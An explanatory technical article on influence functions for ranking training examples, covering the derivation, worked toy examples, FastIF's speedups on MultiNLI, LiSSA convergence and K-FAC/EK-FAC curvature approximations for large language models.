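# Fast influence functions for ranking training examples in large models and correcting model errors

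## What does an influence score measure, and why is it expensive?

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if one training example had counted slightly more or less during training. Repeating the estimate for every example lets a developer rank the training set by influence on that output. If the output is an error, the developer can check the top-ranked examples for wrong labels or misleading documents instead of searching through hundreds of thousands of examples.

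The method comes from statistics, where Cook, Weisberg and others developed it in the 1970s and 1980s as a check on regression models. Their datasets were small. One 1980 paper had 24 examples and 10 parameters. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted the method to modern machine learning, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied it to language models with 810 million or more parameters. The formula has hardly changed, and much of the later work has gone into reducing the computation it requires.

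### Loss, gradient, Hessian and fine-tuning

A neural network computes an output from an input using many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The loss on an example measures how badly the model does on it. For a model that chooses among labels, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The training loss is the average loss over all training examples, and training searches for parameters that make it small.

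The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, that give how fast the loss rises as that parameter rises. A training program computes the gradient on a handful of examples, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The Hessian is a table of second derivatives, which give how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each parameter changes. It has p rows and p columns for a model with p parameters, and it describes the curvature of the loss. If the training loss is the height of a landscape and the trained model sits at the bottom of a valley, strong curvature means steep walls. A sideways push on the model shifts the lowest point only a little if the walls are steep, but a long way if the valley is shallow.

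Language models are usually trained in stages. Pre-training uses a very large body of general text, and fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set chosen for a particular task. An influence ranking can cover either set, and the choice affects what the ranking explains. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* deals with pre-trained models, so its rankings help explain how a model became able to produce a response, but not why the finished assistant produces that response rather than another.

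### From retraining to a formula

The direct way to measure what a training example contributed is leave-one-out retraining. A researcher trains one model on the full training set and another on the set without that example, then compares their losses on a query, which is the model output or test example the researcher wants to trace back to the training data. Ranking all n examples takes n further training runs. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) calls this infeasible for large language models, and it is slow even for much smaller ones.

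Koh and Liang replace the second training run with a derivative. Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z with parameters θ, and let R(θ) be the training loss, which is the average of L over the n examples. If one example z gets a small extra weight ε, training minimises R(θ) + ε L(z, θ) and produces parameters θ(ε). Setting ε = 0 gives the ordinary trained parameters, and setting ε = −1/n is equivalent to deleting the example, because the extra weight exactly cancels its share of the average.

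At the bottom of a valley the ground is level. The gradient, written ∇, of the new objective is therefore zero at θ(ε):

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Let Δ be the shift in the parameters, θ(ε) − θ(0). For a small shift, the first term is roughly the old gradient ∇R(θ(0)) plus the Hessian H times Δ. The old gradient is zero, because ordinary training also ended at a minimum. In the second term, the change in ∇L(z) over the shift, multiplied by ε, is a product of two small quantities and drops out. What remains is HΔ + ε ∇L(z) ≈ 0, or

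Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. The loss on a query q then changes by the query's own gradient times this shift. Dividing by ε gives the influence score:

I(z, q) = −∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The score is the negative of the query's gradient times the inverse Hessian times the training example's gradient. All three are computed from the trained model, so the formula needs no second training run. Removing z changes its weight by −1/n, so the loss on the query should change by about −I(z, q)/n. The last step of the derivation works for any quantity that varies smoothly with the parameters. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) replaces the query's loss with a score for a single component inside a language model.

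The derivation makes three assumptions. First, training has reached a minimum, so the old gradient is zero. Second, the Hessian has an inverse. This fails if the loss is flat in some direction, because inverting a curvature of zero means dividing by zero. Koh and Liang ensure both by assuming a strictly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Third, the change in weight is small. This condition is the easiest to meet, because deleting one example out of hundreds of thousands changes very little. The first two usually fail in neural networks, where the formula approximates something other than leave-one-out retraining, as *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) points out.

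### Ten numbers

The formula is easy to check by hand for a model with a single parameter θ. In this example, the training data are ten numbers, nine equal to 2 and one equal to 12, and the loss is half squared error, L(z, θ) = ½(z − θ)². The best fit is the mean, 3. The gradient on an example z is θ − z, and the Hessian is 1 everywhere.

Let the query be a new number, 0. Its loss is ½ · 3² = 4.5 and its gradient is 3. The training example at 12 has gradient 3 − 12 = −9, so its score is −(3 · 1 · −9) = 27. Removing it should change the query's loss by −27/10 = −2.7. Refitting without the 12 gives a mean of 2 and a query loss of 2, so the actual change is −2.5, close to the estimate.

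| Example removed | Its gradient | Its score | Estimated change in loss | Change after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 12 | −9 | 27 | −2.7 | −2.5 |
| One of the 2s | 1 | −3 | +0.3 | +0.34 |

The estimate of −2.7 differs from the true change of −2.5 because the formula approximates a curve with a straight line. It multiplies the slope of the query's loss at the starting point, which is 3, by an estimated shift of −0.9. The mean actually falls by 1, and the slope falls from 3 to 2 as it does. With a thousand numbers in the same proportions, the score of a 12 is still 27, but deleting one changes its weight by only a thousandth. The estimate is then −0.0270, and the true change is −0.02699.

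A score depends on both the training example and the query. For a query at 10, the same 12 has a score of −63, because it pulls the mean towards the query. The ten scores for the query at 0 add up to zero (27 less nine times 3). Scores for any query do the same, because the gradients of the training examples add up to zero at a minimum of the training loss. So unless every score is zero, some examples are scored as harmful to any given query, even in a dataset without mistakes.

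In this example the Hessian is 1 and has no effect. With more parameters, it can change whether a training example appears to help or hurt a prediction. Koh and Liang found this with a simple classifier (logistic regression) that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out the inverse Hessian, every training 7 appeared to help the model classify a test 7 correctly, and every training 1 appeared to hurt. The full formula showed that many of the harmful images were themselves 7s, drawn so differently that they made the test image look less like a 7 to the classifier. The inverse Hessian also gives more influence to examples whose gradients point in directions where moving the parameters raises the loss on the rest of the training data only slightly. Influence also depends on the size of the training example's own gradient, which tends to be large when the model fits the example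 badly. This is why the lone 12 has an influence nine times the size of any single 2's.

### Helpful and harmful

A positive score means that extra weight on the training example would raise the loss on the query. If the loss is measured on the correct answer, examples with positive scores are harmful and examples with negative scores are helpful. The 12 is harmful to the query at 0, and each 2 is helpful. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, interpret the sign the same way.

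Other papers reverse the sign. Sindlinger and colleagues drop the minus sign because they estimate the effect of removing an example instead of adding weight to it. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a positive score for an example that reinforces the model's behaviour. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) also reverses the sign, but it measures the loss on the label the model predicted, whether or not that label is correct. When the prediction is wrong, an example with a high score strengthens the error, so it is usually harmful to the correct answer.

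"Harmful" describes an example's effect on one query and does not imply that the example is faulty. Koh and Liang trained a classifier on the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the 21 who had not, and the classifier then misjudged many of the children in the test set. When they took one misjudged child as the query, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next examples in the ranking. The three readmitted children were harmful and the fourth was helpful. Inspecting the classifier's parameters had not exposed the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a child. All four records were accurate, and the problem came from the 20 deleted records, which could not appear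 in a ranking of the remaining data.

### Natural language inference and MultiNLI

The best-documented early measurement of the cost comes from natural language inference, a task in which the model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels. Entailment means that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is, contradiction means that it must be false, and neutral means that neither holds. "I am a lacto-vegetarian" paired with "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy" is neutral, since a person can avoid meat without loving cheese.

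*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced the MultiNLI dataset for this task. The premises come from ten genres of American English, including fiction, government reports, travel guides and telephone calls. Crowdworkers wrote three hypotheses for each premise: one definitely correct, one that might be correct and one definitely incorrect. The training set has 392,702 pairs from five of the genres. Another 40,000 pairs, from all ten, are reserved for development and testing.

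Four more people labelled each of those reserved pairs, and the majority label differed from the writer's intended label in 5.6 per cent of cases. The training pairs had no such check. If they are of similar quality, around 22,000 of them carry a label that most readers would reject, too many to find by hand in a set of this size. An influence ranking could narrow the search. For example, if a model labels a test pair "entailment" when the correct label is "neutral", that pair can be used as the query. The harmful training pairs are then the ones that would make "neutral" even less probable if they were given more weight.

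### Two costs

The first difficulty is computing the inverse Hessian. For n examples and p parameters, forming and inverting the matrix takes on the order of np² + p³ operations (Koh and Liang), and storing it takes memory of order p² (Deng and colleagues). For a model with 14.7 million trainable parameters, small by present standards, the Hessian has more than 200 trillion entries, which would fill over 860 terabytes at four bytes each.

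Computing an influence score doesn't require the whole matrix, because the formula uses the inverse Hessian only in a product with the query's gradient. This inverse-Hessian-vector product is a list of p numbers. Koh and Liang estimate it by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Hessian. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as a gradient and doesn't require storing the Hessian. They compute the estimate once per query and reuse it for every training example.

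The second large computation is the scan of the training set. For each of the n examples, the program computes a gradient, multiplies it entry by entry with the stored product, and sums the results into a single score. This takes on the order of np operations, in theory far fewer than p³. But ordinary training uses only the average gradient of each batch, while the scan uses every example's gradient separately, and each new query requires a new scan. Storing the gradients would avoid recomputing them, but for 390,000 examples and 14.7 million parameters they would take up about 23 terabytes.

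Guo, Rajani and colleagues (2020) timed both steps on MultiNLI in *FASTIF*. They fine-tuned BERT-base, a pre-trained language model, and froze its first nine layers to save computation, which left the 14.7 million trainable parameters in the example above. Ranking the roughly 390,000 training pairs for one query took more than two hours on a single graphics processor. The inverse-Hessian-vector product took minutes, and the scan took nearly all the remaining time. At that rate, tracing a hundred errors would take more than eight days. *FASTIF* reduces the time for one query to about a minute and a half on four processors, mostly by scanning far fewer examples.

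## How did FastIF cut one ranking from hours to minutes?

FastIF, which Guo and colleagues circulated in 2020 and published in 2021, speeds up influence rankings with a set of simple changes. With the original method, researchers had to accept long computations or work at a smaller scale, as *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* did by using a smaller model and dataset. Kobayashi and colleagues had tried to reduce the computation for single scores by changing how the model is trained. FastIF leaves the formula and the trained model unchanged. It saves time by scoring only training examples that resemble the query, estimating the inverse-Hessian-vector product with settings that need less computation, and dividing the work among several graphics processors.

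These experiments used a partly frozen BERT-base, which is small by present standards. It had 14.7 million trainable parameters, and a language model with 7 billion parameters has almost 500 times that many.

### Choosing candidates by similarity

A developer usually reads only the top of a ranking, so most of the 390,000 scores for a MultiNLI query go unused. Guo and colleagues assumed that the most influential training pairs would tend to resemble the query. They compared pairs by the model's final representation, the list of numbers from which its last layer computes a label. To pre-select candidates for each query, the program uses nearest-neighbour search to find the k training pairs whose representations are closest to the query's in straight-line distance. It then computes influence scores only for those k pairs.

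The search takes little time because a representation is far shorter than a gradient. BERT-base represents a pair with 768 numbers, so the representations for the whole training set take up about 1.2 gigabytes, compared with about 23 terabytes for the gradients. The program computes the representations once and reuses them for every query.

Similarity is only a rough guide to influence, as the earlier example of ten numbers shows. For the query at 0, the nearest neighbours are the nine 2s, each with a score of −3. The 12 is furthest away but has a score of 27, so pre-selecting nine candidates would discard the most influential example in the dataset.

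As Koh and Liang point out, distance doesn't account for the inverse Hessian or for how well the model fits the training example. A training pair that resembles the query has almost no influence if the model labels it correctly with near certainty, because its gradient is close to zero. A mislabelled pair further from the query can have a large gradient, and so more influence.

A search on gradients would take the fit into account. Before FastIF appeared, *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) proposed computing every training example's gradient at several points during training, loading the gradients into a nearest-neighbour library, and looking up the query's gradient there. The obstacle is storing the gradients, so the paper suggests shortening them.

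### LiSSA on one number

The program also needs the inverse-Hessian-vector product for the query. FastIF estimates it with LiSSA (Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm), which Koh and Liang had adapted from work on optimisation. Let v be the query's gradient and r the product H⁻¹v. Then Hr = v, and rearranging gives r = v + (I − H)r, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. LiSSA starts with r₀ = v and applies the right-hand side over and over:

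r_j = v + (I − H) r_{j−1}

For a single parameter with H = 0.5 and v = 1, the correct answer is 1/0.5 = 2. The first estimate is 1, followed by 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, and 1.875. Each iteration multiplies the remaining error by 1 − H, which is 0.5 here. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents the same calculation as a series, H⁻¹ = I + (I − H) + (I − H)² + …, which here is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + ….

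Other values of H give very different results:

| Curvature H | First four estimates | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 1, 1.99, 2.97, 3.94 | 100 |
| 2.5 | 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.63 | 0.4 |
| −0.5 | 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.13 | −2 |

With H = 0.01, the error shrinks by 1 per cent per iteration, so the estimate takes about 460 iterations to come within 1 per cent of the answer. With H = 2.5, each iteration overshoots by more than the last, and with H = −0.5, the estimates move in the wrong direction. The Hessian of a real model has many directions, each with its own curvature, called an eigenvalue. LiSSA treats each direction like a separate one-number problem, so a single direction whose curvature is too large or negative can ruin the whole estimate.

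To handle excessive curvature, the program scales H by a small factor, runs the recursion, and multiplies the result by the same factor. For H = 2.5 and a factor of 0.2, the scaled curvature is 0.5, the estimates approach 2, and 0.2 × 2 gives the correct 0.4. Zhu and Cangelosi state that the scaled curvature must not exceed 1 in any direction. But the factor applies to every direction, so it also reduces a curvature of 0.01 to 0.002, which takes five times as many iterations. Koh and Liang tune the factor by trial and error when they can't calculate a safe value.

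Damping adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. If λ is larger than the magnitude of the most negative curvature, all the curvatures become positive and the recursion can converge. Damping also speeds up convergence in flat directions, but it changes the result. With λ = 0.1, a curvature of 2.5 becomes 2.6, and the result falls only slightly, from 0.4 to 0.385. A curvature of 0.01 becomes 0.11, and the result falls from 100 to about 9. Damped scores therefore give much less weight to directions in which the training loss is nearly flat. Koh and Liang used λ = 0.01 for an image classifier whose training had not converged.

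Researchers often run LiSSA for a plausible number of iterations and assume that it has converged. *HyperINF* (2024) cites several studies that cast doubt on this assumption.

### One training pair per iteration

The exact Hessian is an average over the whole training set, so multiplying by it once would require processing all 390,000 pairs. LiSSA instead draws a small random sample at each iteration and uses the Hessian of that sample. The amount of computation depends on the number of iterations J, the batch size B (the number of examples in each sample), and the number of independent runs T, whose results the program averages.

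According to Guo and colleagues, the usual practice was a single run with the largest batch that fit on the processor. They tested 700 to 1,300 iterations, batch sizes from 1 to 128, and one or four runs on eight queries. More iterations and larger batches took longer but generally reduced the error. With a batch size of 1, extra runs made up for the lost accuracy. They settled on a batch size of 1, one to four runs, and 1,000 to 2,000 iterations, depending on when the estimate stopped changing. They measured error as the distance from the result of their most computationally intensive setting, so any inaccuracy in that result would not show.

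Koh and Liang had already used batches of one with some success. For a classifier trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, ten runs of 5,000 iterations gave accurate scores, although together they drew only 50,000 images. A single run was noisier but still identified the most influential images.

A batch of one can also fail. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (Klochkov and Liu, 2024) shows that LiSSA can diverge when the batch is too small, even if the average curvature is safe. Suppose one training example in ten has a curvature of 5 and the others have none, so the average is 0.5. With v = 1, drawing a flat example adds 1 to the estimate, and drawing a curved one changes an estimate r to 1 − 4r. A run that starts at 1 and draws nine flat examples reaches 10. A curved example then takes it to −39, nine more flat ones bring it to −30,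 and the next curved one takes it to 121. The average over an enormous number of such runs still approaches 2, but the average of four is useless. A larger batch would fix this, as would a smaller scaling factor with more iterations.

Klochkov and Liu calculate the minimum batch size from the sum of the curvatures and the largest curvature. They recommend at least 100 images for ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million parameters, but only 5 for the larger ResNet-50. For three language models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, the minimum is between 30 and 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a single passage of text usually contains more than that. A MultiNLI classifier makes only one prediction per sentence pair, so a batch of one pair doesn't provide the many predictions that a passage gives a language model.

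Guo and colleagues also tested whether extra runs can replace a larger batch. On ResNet-18, the average of ten runs with batches of 10 converged more slowly than one run with batches of 100, though both used the same amount of data. They chose J by checking for convergence, which somewhat protects their own results, but anyone who applies their settings to another model would have to check again.

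The T runs are independent, so FastIF assigns them to separate processors. The processors pause once to average their estimates, and then each computes the influence scores for its share of the candidates.

### Where the time went

Guo and colleagues timed the combinations on ten MultiNLI queries. The figures are average minutes per query:

| Candidates | Original LiSSA settings, one processor | Fast settings, one processor | Fast settings, four processors |
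|---|---|---|---|
| All (about 390,000) | 120 or more | – | – |
| 10,000 | 14.72 | 6.61 | 2.36 |
| 1,000 | 10.93 | 3.13 | 1.46 |

The fastest combination is 82 times as fast as the original, but it uses four processors instead of one. On a single processor, it is 38 times as fast. Using four processors roughly halves the time per query, so the total processor time nearly doubles. A developer tracing four errors would finish sooner by running each on its own processor, which would take about three minutes for all four instead of nearly six.

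Pre-selection also makes LiSSA the slowest part of the calculation. With the original settings, 9,000 extra candidates add 3.8 minutes, so scoring 1,000 candidates takes about 25 seconds. LiSSA takes nearly all of the remaining ten and a half minutes. The fast settings reduce this to less than three minutes, and at that point cutting the number of candidates further makes little sense.

The speedup made larger experiments practical. Guo and colleagues ranked candidates for 400 wrong predictions. This takes about ten hours at 1.46 minutes per prediction, compared with more than a month at two hours each. They also used the rankings to help a second model imitate the first and to choose examples for correcting errors.

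On larger models LiSSA becomes the main obstacle, because every iteration takes at least as much compute as a gradient. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* notes that accurate results often take thousands of iterations, and instead uses EK-FAC, a compact approximation of the curvature. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) found LiSSA about 10,000 times slower than a method that estimates the strongest curvature directions once and reuses them. That test measured self-influence, an example's influence on its own loss, which is especially hard for LiSSA because every training example needs its own inverse-Hessian-vector product. For a modest number of queries, LiSSA is still possible on models much larger than BERT-base. Klochkov and Liu ran it on models with 7 billion parameters using four processors, with strong damping and a recommended 1,000 to 2,000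 iterations.

### High correlation, low recall

Guo and colleagues compared the fast scores for 20 queries with scores computed without either shortcut. With 1,000 candidates, the Pearson correlation between the scores was 0.998, and the Spearman correlation between the ranking positions was 0.995. Kendall's measure, which compares how the two rankings order each pair of examples, was 0.969, meaning they agreed on about 98 of every 100 pairs. The results for 10,000 candidates were almost identical.

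These correlations cover only the candidates, though Guo and colleagues do not say so explicitly. FastIF computes no scores for the other training examples, which make up more than 97 per cent of the set, so their full scores cannot be compared with anything. For the candidates, both rankings use the same formula and training gradients, and differ only in the LiSSA settings. The correlations therefore show that the faster settings agree with the slower ones. They do not show whether pre-selection chose the right candidates, or whether either estimate is close to the exact product.

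A separate experiment tested how well the nearest-neighbour search chooses candidates. For 100 queries, half of them wrong predictions, Guo and colleagues scored the entire training set and measured recall, the share of the most influential examples that the search had selected. Recall was close to 60 per cent with 50,000 candidates and about 20 per cent with 5,000. Random selection would recover roughly 13 and 1.3 per cent (the paper rounds these to 15 and 1.5), so similarity does help predict influence. But the fastest setting uses only the nearest 1,000 candidates. These are all among the nearest 5,000, so recall at that setting can be no higher than about 20 per cent.

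The correlation can be almost perfect even when the candidates leave out many of the most influential examples. If the candidates included only every fifth example from the top of the full ranking, FastIF could order them perfectly, but its first result would be the fifth most influential example in the training set and its tenth would be the fiftieth. That list may be enough for a developer who wants typical examples of what pushed the model towards an error, but a developer looking for a particular mislabelled pair probably won't find it there.

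Recall also depended on whether the model's prediction was correct. The search recovered more of the most harmful examples than of the most helpful ones for correct predictions, and the reverse for wrong ones. This is unfortunate for debugging, because the harmful examples behind a wrong prediction are the ones a developer would want to inspect for faults. Guo and colleagues suggest that a wrong prediction tends to have a few very helpful examples and many moderately harmful ones. In their figures for 100 wrong predictions on a two-label version of MultiNLI, 73 per cent of the scored candidates were harmful, but the helpful ones had about three times as much influence on average. These figures fit the suggestion, though they too cover only the 1,000 nearest neighbours of each query.

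Ranking more candidates would add less time than the headline timings suggest. On four processors, going from 1,000 to 10,000 candidates adds 54 seconds. If the time keeps growing at that rate, ranking 50,000 candidates would take about six and a half minutes, and ranking the full training set would take about 40 minutes. A few more minutes would thus recover most of the recall lost in the fastest setting, and a developer tracing a handful of important errors could skip pre-selection altogether.

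### Retraining without the top-ranked examples

Guo and colleagues also checked the rankings by retraining the model. They took ten queries, five with correct predictions and five with wrong ones, each with at least 100 harmful or helpful training examples. They removed the 1, 5, 25, 50 or 100 most harmful or most helpful examples, retrained the model and measured the loss on the query again. They did this using the fast ranking, the full ranking and randomly chosen examples.

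On average, removing helpful examples raised the loss and removing harmful ones lowered it. The effects were larger when more examples were removed, which is expected because even 100 examples are less than 0.03 per cent of the training set. The fast and full rankings performed similarly, and both generally did better than random removal. This evidence is limited because each average covers only five queries. The fast ranking could also perform similarly to the full one despite low recall, if the examples FastIF finds are nearly as influential as the ones it misses.

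Two comparisons raise the question of whether influence scores add much to the similarity search. *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (2021) found simple similarity measures fairly competitive with influence functions on language tasks. *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (2021) found that removing a test example's nearest neighbours and retraining the model had almost the same effect as removing its most influential training examples and retraining. However, to save computation, it ranked influence only within a subsample of 1,000 training examples, which left out most of the training set.

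## How is the inverse Hessian approximated in models with billions of parameters?

FastIF sped up LiSSA but still had to run it again for every query. The main alternative is to build a compact approximation of the curvature once, invert it directly, and reuse it for every query. Grosse, Bae and colleagues did this for models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. Their approximation, EK-FAC (Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), has since become a common baseline. The first of its several simplifications is to replace the Hessian with a better-behaved matrix.

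### The Gauss-Newton matrix

In a network whose training stopped early, the loss can curve downwards in some directions, which gives the influence score the wrong sign there. For a model with one parameter θ and output f(θ), the second derivative of the loss ℓ has two terms:

ℓ″(f) · f′(θ)² + ℓ′(f) · f″(θ)

The first term is never negative for the usual losses, which are convex in the model's output. The second comes from the curvature of the output as a function of the parameters and can have either sign. Keeping only the first term gives the Gauss-Newton matrix, G, and is equivalent to treating the output as linear in the parameters.

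Suppose the output is θ², the target is 4, and the loss is half the squared error. At θ = 1, the two terms are 4 and −6, so the true curvature is −2 and the Gauss-Newton value is 4. At θ = 2, the output equals the target, so the second term vanishes and both values are 16. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) explains that the same happens in a network that fits every training example almost perfectly. An average gradient of zero does not guarantee this, because errors on different examples can cancel in the gradient without cancelling in the second term.

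G can still be zero in some directions, so damping is still necessary. The damped matrix G + λI always has an inverse. With these changes, the score instead approximates the effect of giving an example extra weight while a penalty keeps the model close to its current parameters and outputs.

For a language model, G also equals the average of g gᵀ, where g is the gradient of the log-probability of an output sampled from the model's own predictions. This makes it possible to estimate G from gradients, without computing second derivatives. The outputs have to come from the model, because gradients on the actual training labels give a different matrix with less favourable properties.

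### K-FAC for one linear layer

G has as many entries as the Hessian, so it needs further simplification. K-FAC, originally developed to speed up training, begins by ignoring curvature between layers. This leaves one block of G for each layer, and each block can be inverted separately.

A linear layer multiplies a list of inputs a by a matrix of parameters W to produce a list of outputs s = Wa. The parameter in row i and column j connects input j to output i, so its gradient is δᵢaⱼ, where δᵢ is the gradient with respect to output i. The gradient of the whole layer is therefore the product of two short lists, the output gradients and the inputs. For example, with inputs (1, 2) and output gradients (3, −1), the four parameters have gradients 3, 6, −1 and −2.

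For each pair of parameters, the layer's block of G contains the average product of their gradients, E[δᵢaⱼ · δₖaₗ], where E means the average over the data. K-FAC replaces this average with the product of two simpler averages:

E[δᵢaⱼ · δₖaₗ] ≈ E[aⱼaₗ] · E[δᵢδₖ]

The first set of averages forms a matrix A, which describes how the layer's inputs vary together. The second forms a matrix S, which does the same for the output gradients. Both are covariance matrices without the means subtracted. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) calls A and S the input-based and grad-output-based factors. The approximate block is their Kronecker product, A ⊗ S, which contains every entry of A multiplied by every entry of S.

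The program never has to write out this product. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, and so 16.8 million parameters, the savings are enormous:

| | Full block of G | A and S |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 33.6 million |
| Memory at four bytes per entry | about 1,100 terabytes | 134 megabytes |
| Operations to invert, in order of magnitude | 10²¹ | 10¹¹ |

The inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so the program only needs to invert the two small matrices A and S. To multiply the query's gradient by this inverse, it arranges the layer's part of the gradient as a matrix V with the same shape as W and computes S⁻¹VA⁻¹.

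K-FAC assumes that a layer's inputs are statistically independent of its output gradients. Suppose a layer has one input and one output, and the input and the output gradient are each 2 on half the examples and 0 on the rest. If the 2s fall on the same examples, the parameter's gradient is 4 on half the examples and 0 on the rest, so its average square is 8. If the 2s never coincide, the average square is 0. K-FAC gives 4 in both cases, because it multiplies the average squared input, 2, by the average squared output gradient, also 2. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that the approximation is exact for a single training example and for some simple networks made only of linear layers.

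### EK-FAC's corrected eigenvalues

A and S each have perpendicular directions called eigenvectors, each with its own eigenvalue. Pairing an eigenvector of A with one of S gives a direction in the layer's parameters. The layer described above has 4,096 × 4,096 such pairs, as many as it has parameters. K-FAC estimates the curvature in each direction by multiplying the two eigenvalues, and the independence assumption causes errors in these estimates.

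EK-FAC keeps the directions and measures the curvature along them. It takes gradients from a sample of the data, expresses them in those directions, and averages the square of each entry. In the example with one input and one output, this would give the correct values of 8 and 0.

The inverse-Hessian-vector product then takes three steps for each layer. Let Q_A and Q_S be the matrices of eigenvectors:

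1. Express the query's gradient in the new directions: Q_Sᵀ V Q_A.
2. Divide each entry by its corrected eigenvalue plus λ.
3. Convert the result U back to the original parameters: Q_S U Q_Aᵀ.

Inverting a curvature of 0.01, which took LiSSA about 460 iterations in the earlier example, now takes one division. For a square layer, the eigenvectors and corrected eigenvalues need three times as much memory as the layer's parameters. If one side of the layer is four times as wide as the other, as is common in language models, they need 5.25 times as much.

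EK-FAC corrects K-FAC's eigenvalues but keeps its eigenvectors, each of which is a Kronecker product of two smaller vectors. If a block's true eigenvectors don't have this form, EK-FAC computes the correct average curvature along directions that aren't the true eigenvectors. Like K-FAC, it also ignores curvature between layers.

### EK-FAC at 52 billion parameters

Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to four language models with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The largest models previously studied this way were image models with 300 million parameters. They included only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the parameters. The scores therefore omit any influence that acts through the attention layers, which move information between tokens.

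Language models also complicate the independence assumption, because the gradient of a 512-token sequence is the sum of 512 products of inputs and output gradients, one per token. The curvature would be 512 times that of a single token if the tokens' contributions were unrelated, and 512² times if they were identical. Grosse and colleagues expected directions related to grammar to be closer to the first case and directions related to a text's topic to be closer to the second. They computed A and S as if tokens were independent, but measured the corrected eigenvalues on gradients summed over the whole sequence, so that each direction could have its own scale. For the largest models, they also split each layer's curvature into smaller blocks to save memory.

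Leave-one-out retraining took too much compute to use as a check, so Grosse and colleagues compared the influence scores with the response function that damped influence scores approximate. On small regression and image models, they could compute this function accurately for 500 random training examples per query. For the 810-million-parameter language model, they approximated it with many training steps on five queries. EK-FAC scores correlated with the response function about as well as LiSSA scores did, and both did better than gradients without a curvature correction. These results support EK-FAC as a replacement for LiSSA at up to 810 million parameters, but the check was not repeated on the three larger models.

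The slow part of EK-FAC is building the approximation, which happens once per model. After that, each query needs only matrix multiplications, whereas LiSSA has to start over for each one. With ten queries, EK-FAC was orders of magnitude faster, even counting the time to build the approximation.

Approximating the inverse Hessian does not speed up the scan of the training data. Computing gradients for the entire pre-training set would cost as much as pre-training, which Grosse and colleagues put at millions of dollars for models of the time. They searched only a fraction of the data, so they probably missed some of the most influential sequences.

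### From a fine-tuned model back to pre-training

The 52-billion-parameter study covers only pre-trained models. Tracing a fine-tuned model's output back to pre-training data requires a formula that covers both pre-training and fine-tuning. *Multi-Stage Influence Function* (2020) introduced one, but tested it on models in which the pre-trained part stayed frozen and a classifier was added on top. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended it to fine-tuning that changes every parameter.

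They assume that fine-tuning stays close to the pre-trained parameters, and express this as a penalty of (α/2)‖θ − θ_pt‖² on the distance from them. Extra weight on a pre-training example shifts the pre-trained parameters by an amount proportional to H_pt⁻¹∇L(z). The penalty then pulls the fine-tuned parameters along, and the size of the pull depends on the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. Up to a constant factor, the score is

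I(z, q) = −∇L(q)ᵀ (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ H_pt⁻¹ ∇L(z)

with the query's gradient computed on the fine-tuned model and the training example's gradient on the pre-trained one. Suppose α is 0.1. In a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature 0.9, only 10 per cent of a shift in the pre-trained parameters survives fine-tuning. In a flat direction, all of it survives. Fine-tuning therefore reduces the influence of pre-training data most in the directions that matter most to the fine-tuning task.

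Bao and colleagues use EK-FAC for both inverses and pre-select candidates that resemble the query in meaning. They applied the method to dolly-v2-3b, a public model fine-tuned to follow instructions. On a benchmark that traces facts back to training documents, it outperformed the ordinary formula. Their formula assumes a penalty that the actual fine-tuning may not have used, and it is less justified if fine-tuning moved the parameters far.

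### Simpler treatments of curvature

The simplest way to avoid inverting the Hessian is to leave curvature out. TracIn, the method from *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, follows the training process instead. A training step on example z moves the parameters by −η∇L(z), where η is the step size, so the loss on a query q changes by about −η∇L(q)ᵀ∇L(z). TracIn estimates the total effect of z by adding up these changes over every step that used it. This doesn't assume that training reached a minimum, but it requires gradients from several checkpoints saved during training.

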